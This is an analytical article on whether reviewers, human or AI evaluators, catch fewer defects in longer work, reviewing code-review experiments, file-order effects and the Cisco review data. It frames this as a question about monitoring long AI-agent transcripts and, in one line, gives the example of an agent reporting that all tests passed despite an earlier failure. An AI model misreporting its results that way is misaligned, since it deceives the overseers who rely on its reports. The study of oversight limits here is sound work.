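# Does oversight get worse as output gets longer? Evidence from human reviewers and AI evaluators

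## What oversight quality means and what length alone should do to it

In code review, a developer reads a program change that someone else wrote, usually before it goes into the shared code. Suppose a reviewer has an hour to read a 200-line change on Monday and an hour to read a 1,200-line change on Tuesday. Tuesday's review will probably be worse, but "worse" could mean that the reviewer misses a larger share of the mistakes, or only that there are more mistakes to miss. The cause could be a lack of time, which a longer review would fix, or something about long work that extra time would not fix.

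The same question comes up in open-source software, where outsiders can read the code and propose changes. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual routine. An author emails a proposed change, called a patch, to the project's mailing list. One or more people comment, the author revises, and the project accepts or rejects the patch. Projects want patches to be small and self-contained, and some let trusted developers put a change in first and collect comments afterwards.

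Proofreaders do a similar job on prose, marking misspellings, missing words and wrong figures shortly before publication. Most of these errors are visible within a single sentence, but an inconsistency, such as a name spelled differently in chapters two and nine, is not.

In a chart audit, a nurse, doctor or trained coder checks a patient's medical record against a list of criteria, such as whether the patient got the right dose and whether anyone followed up an abnormal blood test. The record of a long hospital stay can run to hundreds of pages, many of them nearly identical.

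An AI evaluator is a language model that grades, checks or flags the work of a person or another model. It often reads the transcript of an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps instead of answering one question. The transcript is the full record of the agent's messages, its calls to outside tools and the results of those calls. Transcripts can be far longer than a person would willingly read, which is a large part of why people give them to AI evaluators.

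### What to measure

The central measure is recall, the share of the defects present that a reviewer finds. If a change contains ten mistakes and the reviewer reports seven, recall is 70%. Code review researchers call this effectiveness. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli pair it with efficiency, the number of defects found per hour. The two can move in opposite directions, since a reviewer who skims a lot of code may find more defects per hour while missing most of the defects present.

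A reviewer who objected to every line would have perfect recall, so a study also has to count false alarms, meaning reported defects that are not defects. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a guide for people who plan rescues at sea, explains where false alarms come from by separating detection, which is noticing that something is there, from recognition, which is working out whether it is the thing you were looking for. In the guide's example, the International Ice Patrol's radar picks up ships as well as icebergs, so operators have to compute each object's course and speed to rule out the ships. A code reviewer can fail at either step, by never looking properly at the bad line or by looking at it and judging it fine.

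Recall is hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody knows how many defects there were to find. Open-source developers do not even record the defects they do find, so Rigby and colleagues counted the "issues" that reviewers raised, which included questions and false alarms. Experimenters instead plant errors, called seeded defects, and can calculate recall directly because they know where all of them are.

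Workplace studies mostly cannot do that, so they use finding density, the number of defects found per unit of length, typically per 1,000 lines of code. Finding density tracks recall only if defects are equally common everywhere, and they aren't. An article on CM Crossroads, which presents a review-tool seller's study of its own product, says to expect at least 50 defects per 1,000 lines in new code and perhaps 20 to 30 in mature code. It adds that the language, the type of development and the goals of the software can easily upset such rules. If a reviewer catches 90% of the defects in both a 200-line change with 4 defects and a 1,200-line change with 12, finding density drops from 18 per 1,000 lines to 9, even though recall is the same.

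Plotting defect density against size can also mislead for a purely arithmetical reason. If the number of defects had nothing to do with size, dividing it by size would still produce a falling curve, because larger pieces have larger denominators. In *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software*, El-Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2000) traced a popular belief among software engineers to this artifact. Several earlier studies had plotted faults divided by size against size and reported that small software components contain more faults per line than medium-sized ones. Some had concluded that programmers should stop breaking programs into small parts. In two C++ systems and a commercial Java application, El-Emam and colleagues found that faults rose smoothly with size, with no threshold above which a component suddenly became worse. They studied the faults that components contain, not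 the ones reviewers catch, but the same arithmetic applies to review. A reviewer who reports four defects in every change, whatever its length, has a finding density of 20 per 1,000 lines on a 200-line change and 3.3 on a 1,200-line change.

Two more quantities describe the conditions of a review. Review rate is how much material someone reads per hour, and its inverse is the time per unit, such as minutes per 100 lines. Reviewer load is the total work the person faces in a session, a day or a queue. Load differs from length, which is a property of a single item. Long items add to load, but a reviewer can also have a heavy load of short items. For example, six unrelated 200-line changes contain as many lines as a single 1,200-line change.

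For an AI evaluator, the nearest equivalent to time per unit is how much computation it spends on each stretch of the material, for instance how much reasoning it writes out before giving a verdict. Load might mean the number of separate items or questions in one request.

### More chances to miss

Even if recall does not change with length, a longer piece of work is less likely to come out of review free of defects, because it has more of them to catch. If a reviewer catches each defect independently with probability r, the chance of catching all k defects is r^k. With r = 0.9, that chance is 35% for 10 defects and about 0.5% for 50.

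If a reviewer catches 90% of defects however long the work is, recall stays flat as the number of defects grows from 10 to 50, but the chance of catching all of them falls sharply. The expected number of misses rises from one to five. Both measures are correct, and which one matters depends on how much harm a miss does. For typos in a long manual, five misses in fifty is tolerable, so recall is the sensible measure. If a single undetected action in an agent's transcript could do serious damage, the chance of catching every defect is the measure that matters, and high recall is less reassuring than it sounds. To have a 90% chance of catching all 50 defects, the reviewer would need about a 99.8% chance of catching each one.

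This result depends partly on the assumption of independence. Reviewers differ, and if half of them catch nearly everything while the other half are careless, the group's clean-sweep rate is higher than its average recall would suggest, because the good half still often catches every error. The rate is lower than average recall would suggest when some defects are harder to spot than others. If nobody ever spots one particular error, the chance of a clean sweep is zero, however easy the other forty-nine are.

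None of this is caused by lapses in attention, and dividing the work among reviewers does not reduce it. Six reviewers who each read a sixth of the code and catch 90% of its defects will miss as many defects, on average, as one reviewer who reads all of it and catches 90%.

### The same hour spread over more lines

On Tuesday the reviewer had six times as much code and the same hour. A simple model shows what this should do:

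recall = 1 − exp(−t/c)

Here t is the time spent in minutes per 100 lines, exp is the exponential function, and c is a constant for how hard the defects are to find. If c is 10, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on every 100 lines finds 63% of the defects. In another ten minutes per 100 lines, the reviewer finds 63% of the rest, which brings recall to 86%, and a third ten minutes brings it to 95%. The reviewer finds fewer defects with each extra minute because fewer remain.

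Now give the reviewer exactly one hour, and let the code contain 2 defects per 100 lines.

| Lines in the change | Minutes per 100 lines | Defects present | Recall | Defects found | Defects missed | Found per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 4 | 95% | 3.8 | 0.2 | 19 |
| 600 | 10 | 12 | 63% | 7.6 | 4.4 | 12.6 |
| 1,200 | 5 | 24 | 39% | 9.4 | 14.6 | 7.9 |

The columns tell quite different stories about one and the same reviewer. Recall falls by more than half. Finding density falls with it, as it should, because in this example defects are equally common everywhere. But the number of defects found goes up, from 3.8 to 9.4, and since the time is always one hour, so does efficiency. A team that judged its reviewers by defects found per hour would conclude that big changes bring out the best in them. (There is a limit to this. However long the change, the model never lets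 the reviewer find more than 12 defects in the hour.)

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody measured c = 10 and a different value would change all the percentages. The form of the formula has a firmer basis in search theory, which began in the Second World War when a US Navy research group wanted an efficient way to find hostile submarines, as *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) recounts. A searcher with a fixed amount of effort can search a small area thoroughly or a large one thinly. The chance of finding a submarine that is there depends on the effort per unit of area, which corresponds to minutes per 100 lines in a review.

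Some evidence from human visual search supports the curve. *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019) reviews work on how people find targets in images. In an experiment by Krendel and Wodinsky, observers of nearly equal skill looked for a small bright spot on a uniform background, and their success over time followed the exponential form. The success of trained Army personnel looking for military targets in rural scenes followed it approximately. I would not rely on the exact formula for finding logic errors in a program, because that task differs from finding a vehicle in a field.

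The same article gives two reasons for caution. The first is that soldiers often fail to find a target even with unlimited time, so the full version of the formula multiplies everything by a ceiling that may be below 1. This ceiling corresponds to the Coast Guard's recognition step, because a reviewer who does not know how a library function behaves can look at an incorrect call indefinitely without seeing the error. With a ceiling of 80%, recall in the three rows of the table would be 76%, 51% and 31%, and extra time could not raise any of them above 80%. The second reason is that people vary a lot. Among 42 observers who searched 69 simulated images from two generations of sensor, the best had a ceiling 76% above the average performer's on the older imagery and 36% above it on the newer. If a study gave short changes to one group of reviewers and long changes to another, a difference between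 people could easily look like an effect of length.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer searches more or less at random, sometimes checking the same spot twice. A reviewer who reads systematically should do better. *The Theory of Search* makes this point about everyday searches, where an organized pattern works better than a haphazard one, especially for small things that blend into the background.

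The model has no penalty for length itself, and recall depends only on the total time spent per line. If the reviewer has six hours for the 1,200 lines instead of one, t returns to 30 minutes per 100 lines and recall returns to 95%. Cutting the change into six pieces of 200 lines and spending ten minutes on each leaves t at 5 and recall at 39%. A second reviewer with a second hour would raise recall to 63%, whether the two split the code between them or both read all of it. The second case assumes that they miss things independently, which *What probability distribution describes search?* says is not established. If smaller portions help in practice, then either they get people to spend more time per line or the model has left something out.

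A sensible reviewer would spend more time on a longer change. Researchers have studied what speed of visual inspection best balances time against errors. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* extends earlier models that calculate this speed for random search. The same reasoning applies to the example. Suppose every defect found in review saves 50 minutes of repair later. The reviewer should then keep reading until the next minute is expected to save less than a minute of repair. With 2 defects per 100 lines and c = 10, that point comes after about 23 minutes per 100 lines, at a recall of 90%. This rate doesn't depend on the length of the change, so a 200-line change should get about 46 minutes and a 1,200-line change about four and a half hours.

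People seem to spend less time per unit when they review longer work, even without a deadline. When Baum and colleagues let developers take as long as they liked, the developers spent about 27 minutes per 100 lines on a 31-line change and about 5 minutes per 100 lines on a 490-line one. A reviewer with no deadline can still stop after a roughly fixed time because they run out of patience or have other things to do. So giving participants unlimited time does not ensure that time per unit stays the same.

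### Lower recall at the same pace

When people say that oversight gets worse with length, they usually mean something stronger than either of these. They mean that a reviewer who spends 30 minutes on every 100 lines will still find a smaller share of the defects in a long piece than in a short one. Arithmetic can't settle whether that is true, so the claim needs evidence.

Length could make oversight worse in several ways. Six hours of reading is tiring, so a reviewer may perform worse toward the end. Psychologists call one version of this the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection during a long, monotonous watch for rare signals. By line 1,100, the reviewer may also have forgotten what was in line 40. There may also be position effects, where the chance of catching a defect depends on where it lies. For example, the reviewer may read the opening more carefully than the middle. A language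 model does not get tired the way a person does, but it could still have trouble using information from the middle of a long input or keeping track of many details at once.

Each of these makes c in the formula larger for long work. Suppose c is 10 for a short change and 15 for a long one. Recall then falls from 95% to 86% at 30 minutes per 100 lines, and from 63% to 49% at 10 minutes. The same increase in c lowers recall less when reviewers have plenty of time, so an experiment that gives them plenty could find almost no effect of length, even if the effect would be clear in a workplace where reviewers are rushed.

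Length could also help. A reviewer who has read 800 lines by the same author knows that author's habits, and a mistake is easier to spot the third time it appears than the first. A longer excerpt may also contain the definition that shows a line to be wrong. I don't think the direction of the effect is obvious before looking at the data.

### Defects that lie between parts

A delocalised defect is an error that a reader can see only by combining information from separate parts of the work. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2000), in *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, analysed the hard-to-find defects from a code inspection experiment and described many of them as "delocalised" because the information needed to recognise them was scattered through the software.

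Baum and colleagues give an example from a text editor, where a change lets users rearrange the columns in a file browser. In one file, a function for moving a column expects two numbers, the old position followed by the new one. In another file, the line that calls this function supplies the new position first. Each piece looks correct by itself, so a reviewer has to remember one while reading the other to find the mistake. The same is true of a drug order on page 12 of a medical chart and an allergy note on page 190, or an agent's report that all tests passed and the failed test eighty steps earlier.

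For defects like these, the natural unit is a pair of parts. A piece with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 parts make 45 pairs and 40 parts make 780. Quadrupling the length here multiplies the number of pairs by more than seventeen. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each part takes an hour on the short piece, or 80 seconds per pair, and four hours on the long one, or about 18 seconds per pair. The reviewer therefore has less time for each comparison in the long piece, despite reviewing both at the same pace.

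That is close to a worst case, because most pairs of parts are unrelated and a competent reviewer doesn't compare them all. Instead, the reviewer follows a function call to its definition or looks up a name. If each part is linked to only two or three others, the number of comparisons worth making grows only in proportion to length. But the reviewer has to know which parts are linked, and can miss an error by not checking one of those links.

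Chunking means dividing the work into consecutive pieces and checking each one separately. If the 40 parts are split into four chunks of 10, each chunk contains 45 pairs, for a total of 180. The other 600 pairs span two chunks, so a checker who sees one chunk at a time cannot compare them. Chunking may well restore recall for errors that sit in one place while missing every error that can only be found by comparing parts in different chunks. Each extra chunk also adds another chance of a false alarm.

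### What a study has to hold fixed

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know which defects the material contains, which in practice means seeding them. They should report recall per defect as well as whether the reviewer caught every defect. The defects in the short and long versions have to be equally hard to find. The cleanest design puts the same defect, with the same surrounding lines, into both versions and has the same people review short and long material, so that differences in skill cancel out. Studies should also count delocalized defects separately and report how far apart their halves lie.

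Studies of length also have to account for review time. If everyone gets one hour regardless of length, recall should fall under the search model, so a fall isn't evidence that long work is harder in itself. If reviewers choose their own time, researchers have to record it and compare people who spent similar minutes per 100 lines. Studies of existing records can do this only by statistical adjustment. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) used two sets of programs, 371 and 246 of them, to estimate the effect of review rate while controlling for other factors. This kind of adjustment is less reliable when it leaves out relevant factors.

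Load is hard to separate from length because, at a constant pace, a longer change takes longer to read and leaves the reviewer more tired by the end. A study can separate them by comparing one change of 1,200 lines with six unrelated changes of 200 lines, read in one sitting at the same pace, with the seeded defects at matching points in the session. Reviewers in both groups will then have read the same amount when they reach each defect. If recall falls equally in both groups, the cause is load, and smaller changes will not help unless the reviewer also gets a break or a shorter queue. If recall falls further for the single long change, something about length itself is causing the extra drop.

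## Experiments that change how much code a reviewer reads

The code experiment closest to that design is one in which Baum and colleagues let developers review for as long as they liked. Fifty people finished it, 46 of them professionals, and the median participant spent 84 minutes. Each person reviewed one small change and then two large ones in a web browser, with the old code on the left and the new code on the right, as in an ordinary review tool. All three changes came from the history of jEdit, an open-source text editor for programmers, and no participant had contributed to it.

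Of the two large changes, Change A replaced an old way of running background tasks with a new one, which meant moving a lot of code around. Change B let users search for whole words and for text patterns at the same time, and had fewer lines but more complicated logic. Three of the 22 defects were already in the original code. The researchers planted the rest, which ranged from a misspelled message to a fault that could make the program stall. They told participants to report anything they suspected, even if they weren't sure. That is a sensible way to measure recall, but it provides little evidence about false alarms.

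| Change | Lines shown | Mean minutes | Minutes per 100 lines | Defects present | Recall, all defects | Recall, defects in one place | Recall, delocalized defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 8.5 | 27 | 3 | 59% | 50% | 76% |
| Large A | 490 | 23.9 | 4.9 | 9 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Large B | 233 | 26.9 | 11.5 | 10 | 35% | 41% | 21% |

Reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in each of the large ones. The number of defects found per 1,000 lines fell much further, from 57 to 6 on change A, mostly because the researchers had put three defects into the small change's 31 lines.

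### The same type of mistake in a small and a large change

The overall figures compare different defects, and those in the small change may have been easier to find. So Baum and colleagues planted one type of defect in both the small change and change A. It was a function call that passes two arguments in the wrong order, as in the column-moving example, and it appeared once in the small change and twice in change A.

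Half of the participants, 25 people, got change A as their first large review. Of these, 19 had found the swap in the small change, and 9 found the first of the two swaps in change A. The same people did both reviews, so the results can be paired. Nine people found both defects, six found neither, ten found only the one in the small change, and nobody found only the one in the large change. If size made no difference, the ten people who found only one defect should have split about evenly between the two changes, and all ten would have found only the one in the small change about once in a thousand tries.

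The other comparisons gave similar results. Of the 25 people who reviewed change A last, 19 found the swap in the small change, 10 found the first swap in change A, and 8 found the second. Recall for this type of defect therefore fell from 76% to between 32% and 40%.

The defect was still not quite the same in both changes. A swapped argument is a delocalized defect, and in the small change its two halves were in neighboring excerpts of code. The small change had only three excerpts, or 3 possible pairs, while change A had fifteen, or 105 pairs. So the researchers ran their matched test on a type of defect that should be especially hard to find in a long change. The last two columns of the table, which follow from the mean counts that Baum and colleagues give, suggest that recall fell less for defects in one place, from 50% to 35% and 41%. This is weak evidence, though, because the small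 change had only two defects of that kind.

### Thinner reading may be enough to explain it

The participants read the large changes much faster, and the search formula roughly estimates how much this alone should affect recall. Setting c, the constant for how hard the defects are to find, to 31 reproduces the 59% recall on the small change. With the same c, the formula predicts 15% recall on change A and 31% on change B, but actual recall was 35% on both. For the swapped arguments, it predicts 22% on change A, where actual recall was 32% to 40%.

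So the developers did better on the large changes than time per line alone would predict. This is probably partly because moved code takes little reading. Another reason is that every review includes some work that doesn't depend on length, such as working out what the change is for, which takes up the largest share of the time on a 31-line change. Extra harm from length isn't needed to explain these numbers, though the comparison can't rule it out because the formula is crude and the defects differed. Baum and colleagues list faster reading and lower motivation as possible causes, alongside mental overload.

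### The second large review

Participants in the experiment also spent less time and found fewer defects as their reviewing load rose. Mean time fell from 30 minutes in the first large review to 21 in the second, and the mean number of defects found fell from 3.68 to 2.98. Half of the participants reviewed change A before change B and half did the reverse, so the first and second large reviews contained the same mix of code.

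In the second large review, reviewers spent 31% less time and found 19% fewer defects than in the first, so their rate rose slightly, from about 7.4 defects per hour to 8.6. The search formula predicts that the lost time alone would cut the count to about 2.7. Reviewers seem to have missed more because they stopped sooner, and there is no sign that they also noticed less per minute. They found about as many delocalized defects as in the first review (0.68 on average, against 0.66).

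It is less clear why the participants stopped sooner. They may have been tired or bored, or they may have hurried because they were running late. They knew roughly how long the experiment was supposed to take but not how many reviews it contained, and the researchers had underestimated the time needed. Fifteen participants worked for one company and did the experiment there, one at a time in a quiet room. Their review times fell less than those of the people who took part online.

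### Working memory and time

Working memory lets people hold a small amount of information in mind while they use it. After the reviews, 45 participants took a working memory test in which they had to remember sequences of three to seven letters while solving simple arithmetic problems between the letters.

Baum and colleagues compared the scores with the number of defects found, using Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship). Tau was 0.24 for delocalized defects and −0.01 for all the others. This difference makes sense, because a reviewer can spot a faulty boundary check by looking at one function, but to spot swapped arguments they have to remember the function's definition until the call comes up, perhaps several files later. A reviewer who has forgotten the definition can scroll back, but only after realizing that there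 is something to check.

The relationship was modest, and many people with high scores still missed most of the delocalized defects. It also doesn't show that overload caused the drop in recall on large changes. If overload were the cause, recall should have dropped more for people with weaker working memory. Baum and colleagues tested for this and found no effect close to statistical significance, although 45 people is a small sample for such a test.

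Review time was the strongest predictor of how many defects a reviewer found. The correlation (tau) between total time and defects found was 0.35 for all defects and 0.44 for delocalized ones. In a regression, ten more minutes over the three reviews was associated with about 0.7 more defects found, out of 22. Time alone accounted for 28% of the variation between people, and no other factor, including experience, improved the prediction enough for the researchers to keep it in the model.

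The search formula predicts this, and finding delocalized defects takes time for comparing code as well as reading it. But the researchers did not assign reviewers different amounts of time. Conscientious reviewers probably spend longer and also look harder, and writing up each defect makes a review longer. Requiring a reviewer to spend another ten minutes might therefore turn up less than 0.7 of an additional defect.

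### Weak points in the design

The small change always came first because it also served as a warm-up. Participants were fresh when they read it, which would raise recall, but they were new to the code and the review tool, which would lower it. Order probably doesn't explain much of the result on swapped arguments. People did about equally well on change A's swaps whether they reviewed it second or third, so fatigue is unlikely to have halved recall between the first review and the second.

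Dropouts are a more serious problem. Ninety-two people submitted at least the small review, but 24 gave up during the first large review and 13 during the second. Those who left had less review practice and had done worse on the small change. The 50 who remained were therefore better reviewers and more patient than the group that started, so the effect of size on ordinary developers may be larger than the experiment measured. In a workplace, a reviewer who loses patience with a long change may also approve it instead of quitting.

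Participants were unfamiliar with the code and could not run it, discuss it with the author or open the rest of the program. It also had far more defects than most real code. One participant said, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad." Finding defects often may keep reviewers more alert than they would be when reading a normal change, which has perhaps one defect or none.

The experiment used only three changes, and the two large ones were more complex than the small one as well as longer. Change A had twice as many lines as change B, but B had the higher cyclomatic complexity (83 against 57), which is a count of the independent routes through the code. Recall was the same on both. Baum and colleagues say that length and complexity may have balanced out, or that recall may already have fallen about as far as it was going to, but they can't tell which. The experiment also can't show where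 between 31 and 233 lines recall starts to fall, so it doesn't support any particular limit on the size of a change.

### Files at the bottom of the list

A long change could also make review worse if reviewers read the later parts less carefully. Most review tools list the changed files alphabetically. Reviewers started with the first file shown in more than half of reviews, and almost 40% of their moves went to the next file in the list, according to slides by Alberto Bacchelli on the Never Work in Theory site (2022).

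*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) studied how the order of files affects code review, first in existing records and then in an experiment. The records covered 219,476 pull requests, which are proposed changes on the code-hosting site GitHub, from 138 popular Java projects. People had left review comments on only 26,685 of them. In pull requests with up to ten files, earlier files received more comments than later ones.

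Fregnan and colleagues adjusted for other factors that could explain this pattern, including whether a file was a test, how many lines it added and deleted, and how many people commented on the request. Test files, for example, often come late in the alphabet, and reviewers comment on them less wherever they are. The team also counted only the first comment in each discussion. In their model, the last file in a five-file request still had about 24% lower odds of getting any comment than the first. Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) summarizes the data more simply, with comments falling by around 16% with each successive file. At that rate, the fifth file gets half as many comments as the first.

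The experiment matters more than the comment counts because comments don't directly measure how many defects reviewers found. A reviewer who has explained a problem in the first file may not repeat it in the fourth, although Fregnan and colleagues found remarks of this kind in only 8 of the 100 requests they checked by hand. Also, nobody knows how many defects the later files contained.

### One change, two defects, two positions

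For the experiment, Fregnan and colleagues wrote a Java change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each and planted two defects in it. In the corner case defect, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 were supposed to get a 10% discount according to the documentation, but the code left out level 2. In the missing break defect, a list of shipping costs by country lacked the instruction that ends the British entry, so British customers also paid the surcharge meant for all unlisted countries.

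The researchers randomly assigned 106 participants to two groups. One group saw the corner-case defect in the first file and the missing-break defect in the last, and the other group saw the reverse. The researchers swapped the files by renaming them, so the order still looked alphabetical. Length was the same for both groups, and only the position of the defects differed.

| Defect | Position of its file | Found it | Missed it | Probability of finding it | Odds of finding it |
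|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case | First | 34 | 22 | 61% | 1.55 |
| Corner case | Last | 18 | 32 | 36% | 0.56 |
| Missing break | First | 26 | 24 | 52% | 1.08 |
| Missing break | Last | 24 | 32 | 43% | 0.75 |

In the main result, developers had 64% lower odds of finding the corner case when its file came last. Odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who missed it, and they fell from 34/22 (1.55) to 18/32 (0.56). The probability of finding it fell from 61% to 36%, a drop of 25 percentage points, or 41% in relative terms. Odds always change by a larger proportion than probabilities do, and the gap is wide when the outcome is common.

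This has already caused confusion in two articles by Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026). *Breaking the Alphabet* states that developers were 64% less likely to detect defects in the last file, but the correct figure is 41%, and only for the corner case. *Does Order Matter?* states that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be detected, which is close to the correct figure of 69% for the corner case, but only by coincidence.

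Recall for the missing break fell by 9 points between the first and last positions. The fall was not statistically significant, but this does not show that position had no effect. With groups of this size, the data are compatible with anything from a 10-point rise to a 28-point fall. That range includes the 25-point fall for the corner case, so the difference between the two defects could be due to chance.

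Combining the results for both defects gives a clearer answer, because every participant had one defect in the first file and one in the last. Of the 50 people who found exactly one defect, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. This is good evidence that a defect's position affects, on average, whether reviewers find it, even in a change of only five short files.

### Why the two defects might differ

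Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the corner case takes more thought. A reviewer has to read the documentation, understand the code and notice that the two don't match. One participant who missed it said they hadn't read the documentation carefully enough. The missing break is a familiar pattern that an experienced programmer can recognize without understanding what the code is for, and one participant who found it said they habitually looked for break statements. Similar numbers of people found the corner case (52) and the missing break (50), so the corner case wasn't harder overall. But it may depend more on careful reading, which reviewers give up first when their attention or patience runs low.

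This explanation is plausible, and Fregnan and colleagues present it as a hypothesis for others to test. If it is right, reviewers of long changes should mainly miss defects that require understanding, and still catch the ones that look wrong at a glance. But the difference between the defects may be chance, so I would not rely much on this explanation.

Time probably explains part of the position effect. The first file was on participants' screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Under the search formula, that reduction would lower recall from 61% to about 48% for the corner case and from 52% to about 41% for the missing break. Actual recall for the missing break was close to this, at 43%, but recall for the corner case fell further than the formula predicts. Time on screen is a rough measure of time spent reviewing a file, because a reviewer may leave the first file open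 while working out what the whole change does.

Most participants didn't notice the effect of position. When the researchers showed them the defects afterwards and asked whether position had influenced them, 73% said no for the corner case and 76% for the missing break. But in the *Breaking the Alphabet* survey of 1,355 developers, 63.9% were concerned that the default file order might make them miss bugs.

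A position effect doesn't prove that longer changes have lower recall. A reviewer with a fixed amount of attention might give most of it to the early files, and reordering the files would then change which defects get caught but not how many. Length would lower recall only if the extra files at the end got less attention and the early files didn't get more.

### Later evidence

The largest follow-up, *Does Order Matter?*, covers 756,814 appearances of files in pull requests from 182 projects. Rahman and colleagues looked at the next pull request that touched each file. If it included a bug fix to that file, they counted the earlier review as having missed a bug. By this measure, the share of files with a missed bug rose from 56.7% for files in the first position in a pull request to 61.5% for those in the thirtieth.

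The effect is tiny, and the measure is poor. It implies that reviewers missed a bug in more than half of these files, which is hard to believe. A file that people are actively working on will often get another fix soon, however careful the last review was. The comparison also mixes the effects of position and size, because only requests with at least thirty files have a thirtieth position.

The share fell and then rose as requests got larger. It was above 60% for requests with two or three files, 35% for those with ten, and above 59% for those with more than twenty. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the share is high for very small requests because they give reviewers too little context. Alternatively, small requests may often belong to a run of fixes to the same file, which would make another fix likely however well anyone reviewed the last one. The figures on comments are easier to interpret.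 Each additional file in a request lowered the odds of a comment on any given file by about 8.7%, so a file in a twelve-file request had roughly 60% lower odds than a file in a two-file request. That is consistent with reviewers spreading their attention more thinly, but it doesn't measure recall.

Recent eye-tracking studies add little evidence. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, in rotated order. They mainly tested whether people read code differently when a label attributes it to an AI model. They also checked whether review order affected how long people's eyes rested on selected passages, and found no credible effect. In Baum's experiment, by contrast, the second review was shorter. But in Khojah's study each file was a separate laboratory review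 with its own ten-minute limit, so participants had less opportunity to neglect the last one. The researchers planted faults in the code but chose not to score who found them. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) gave 37 participants two bug-fixing tasks of equal difficulty, so it doesn't test the effect of size either.

Eye-tracking studies suggest one way length could affect review. As *The effects of change decomposition on code review* recounts, Uwano and colleagues noticed in 2006 that reviewers often read all of the code once before studying individual lines, and that those who cut this first pass short took longer to find the defect. Sharif, Falcone and Maletic repeated the experiment in 2012 with a similar result. A first pass over 490 lines takes much longer than one over 31, so reviewers of long changes may be more tempted to skip it.

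## Workplace records of change size, reading speed and defects found

Many developers limit each code review to 200 to 400 lines. This limit comes from a 2006 study at Cisco Systems. Smart Bear Software, which sells the review tool Code Collaborator, ran the study and summarized it in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. For ten months, 50 developers on three continents used the tool to review every change to Cisco's MeetingPlace conferencing software before it went into the shared code. They completed 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines.

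The tool logged how many lines each review covered and how long people spent on it, but Smart Bear didn't trust the tool's defect counts. According to *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blogger's close reading of the original chapter, the company picked 300 reviews at random and counted defects by reading the discussions. A defect was any code change that would not have happened without the review. 61% of the reviews found no defects, and the average was 32 defects per 1,000 lines. The findings about defects therefore come from at most 300 of the 2,500 reviews.

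Smart Bear advised reviewers to treat 200 lines as a good limit and 400 as the maximum, to read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and to stop after an hour. Developers have few other numerical guidelines. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) notes that most open-source projects set no upper limit on the size of a change, while Google tells its engineers that 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too large. *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* applies Smart Bear's 200-line limit to changes written with AI.

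### The chart behind the 200-line limit

Smart Bear plotted the number of defects found per line against the number of lines under review at Cisco. This density was often high below 200 lines and low above that, and the company concluded that reviewers get worse as they are given more code. But nobody planted defects or knew how many each change contained, so the chart can't show what share the reviewers caught.

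Chance alone would produce much of this shape. Suppose reviewers find an average of 32 defects per 1,000 lines, whatever the size of the change. A 20-line change then yields 0.64 findings on average, so about half of such changes yield none. One finding in 20 lines counts as 50 per 1,000 lines, and one in 10 lines counts as 100, about three times the average. A 400-line change yields about 13 findings on average, and its density will usually be close to 32. The left of the chart would therefore have many zeros and some very high points even if size had no effect. Chance would not raise the average density of small changes, but readers of the chart notice the high points.

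For the blog post *A bogus study on code review* (2017), the blogger recovered 213 individual points from the published file but could not account for the other 87 reviews. Of these points, 147 were at zero, and 138 of those were for changes of 100 lines or fewer. The copy of the chart that circulates online has a vertical scale four times too large. It also has only two points above 400 lines, which is very little evidence for an "absolute maximum" of 400.

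The blogger also argued that the data show the opposite of Smart Bear's claim, because most of the reviews that found nothing were small. That conclusion goes too far, since a 15-line change with no findings may have had no defects.

The totals are also hard to reconcile with the chart. Dividing 3.2 million lines by 2,500 reviews gives an average of 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum, yet the chart has almost no reviews that large. A few very large changes may account for most of the lines, and Smart Bear also pared down the data before analyzing it. Either way, we can learn little about large reviews from the chart.

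Defect density also depends on the kind of code being changed. Jason Cohen, Smart Bear's founder, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that a team changing risky code will assign its best people and then review their work with extra care, "calling out every little thing". Cohen was warning managers not to judge authors by the defects in their code, but the same warning applies to judging reviewers by the defects they find. If small changes are more often delicate fixes to risky code, and large ones more often routine additions, defect density will fall as changes get larger, even if people review large changes just as well.

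### Reading speed and lines on both axes

Smart Bear's second chart plotted defects found per 1,000 lines against reading speed in lines per hour, and defect density again fell as speed rose. Reviewers slower than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average, while 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour were below average. Fast readers plausibly miss more, but the number of lines is the denominator of defect density and the numerator of reading speed, which can produce a falling curve by itself.

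A reviewer can check a change that renames a function in 900 places in a few minutes, and the change probably contains no defects. The chart shows this as a very fast review with a defect density of zero, although the reviewer missed nothing. In *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999) urge caution about an earlier study of code inspections for the same reason, since its equation had size on both sides. Finding defects can also cause slower reviews, because writing them up takes time.

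Two of Smart Bear's other results conflict with the first chart. The company reported that reading speed had no clear relationship with review size, and that reviewers found defects at a roughly constant rate per hour whatever the size. Defects per line equals defects per hour divided by lines per hour, so if neither of those changes with size, defects per line shouldn't either.

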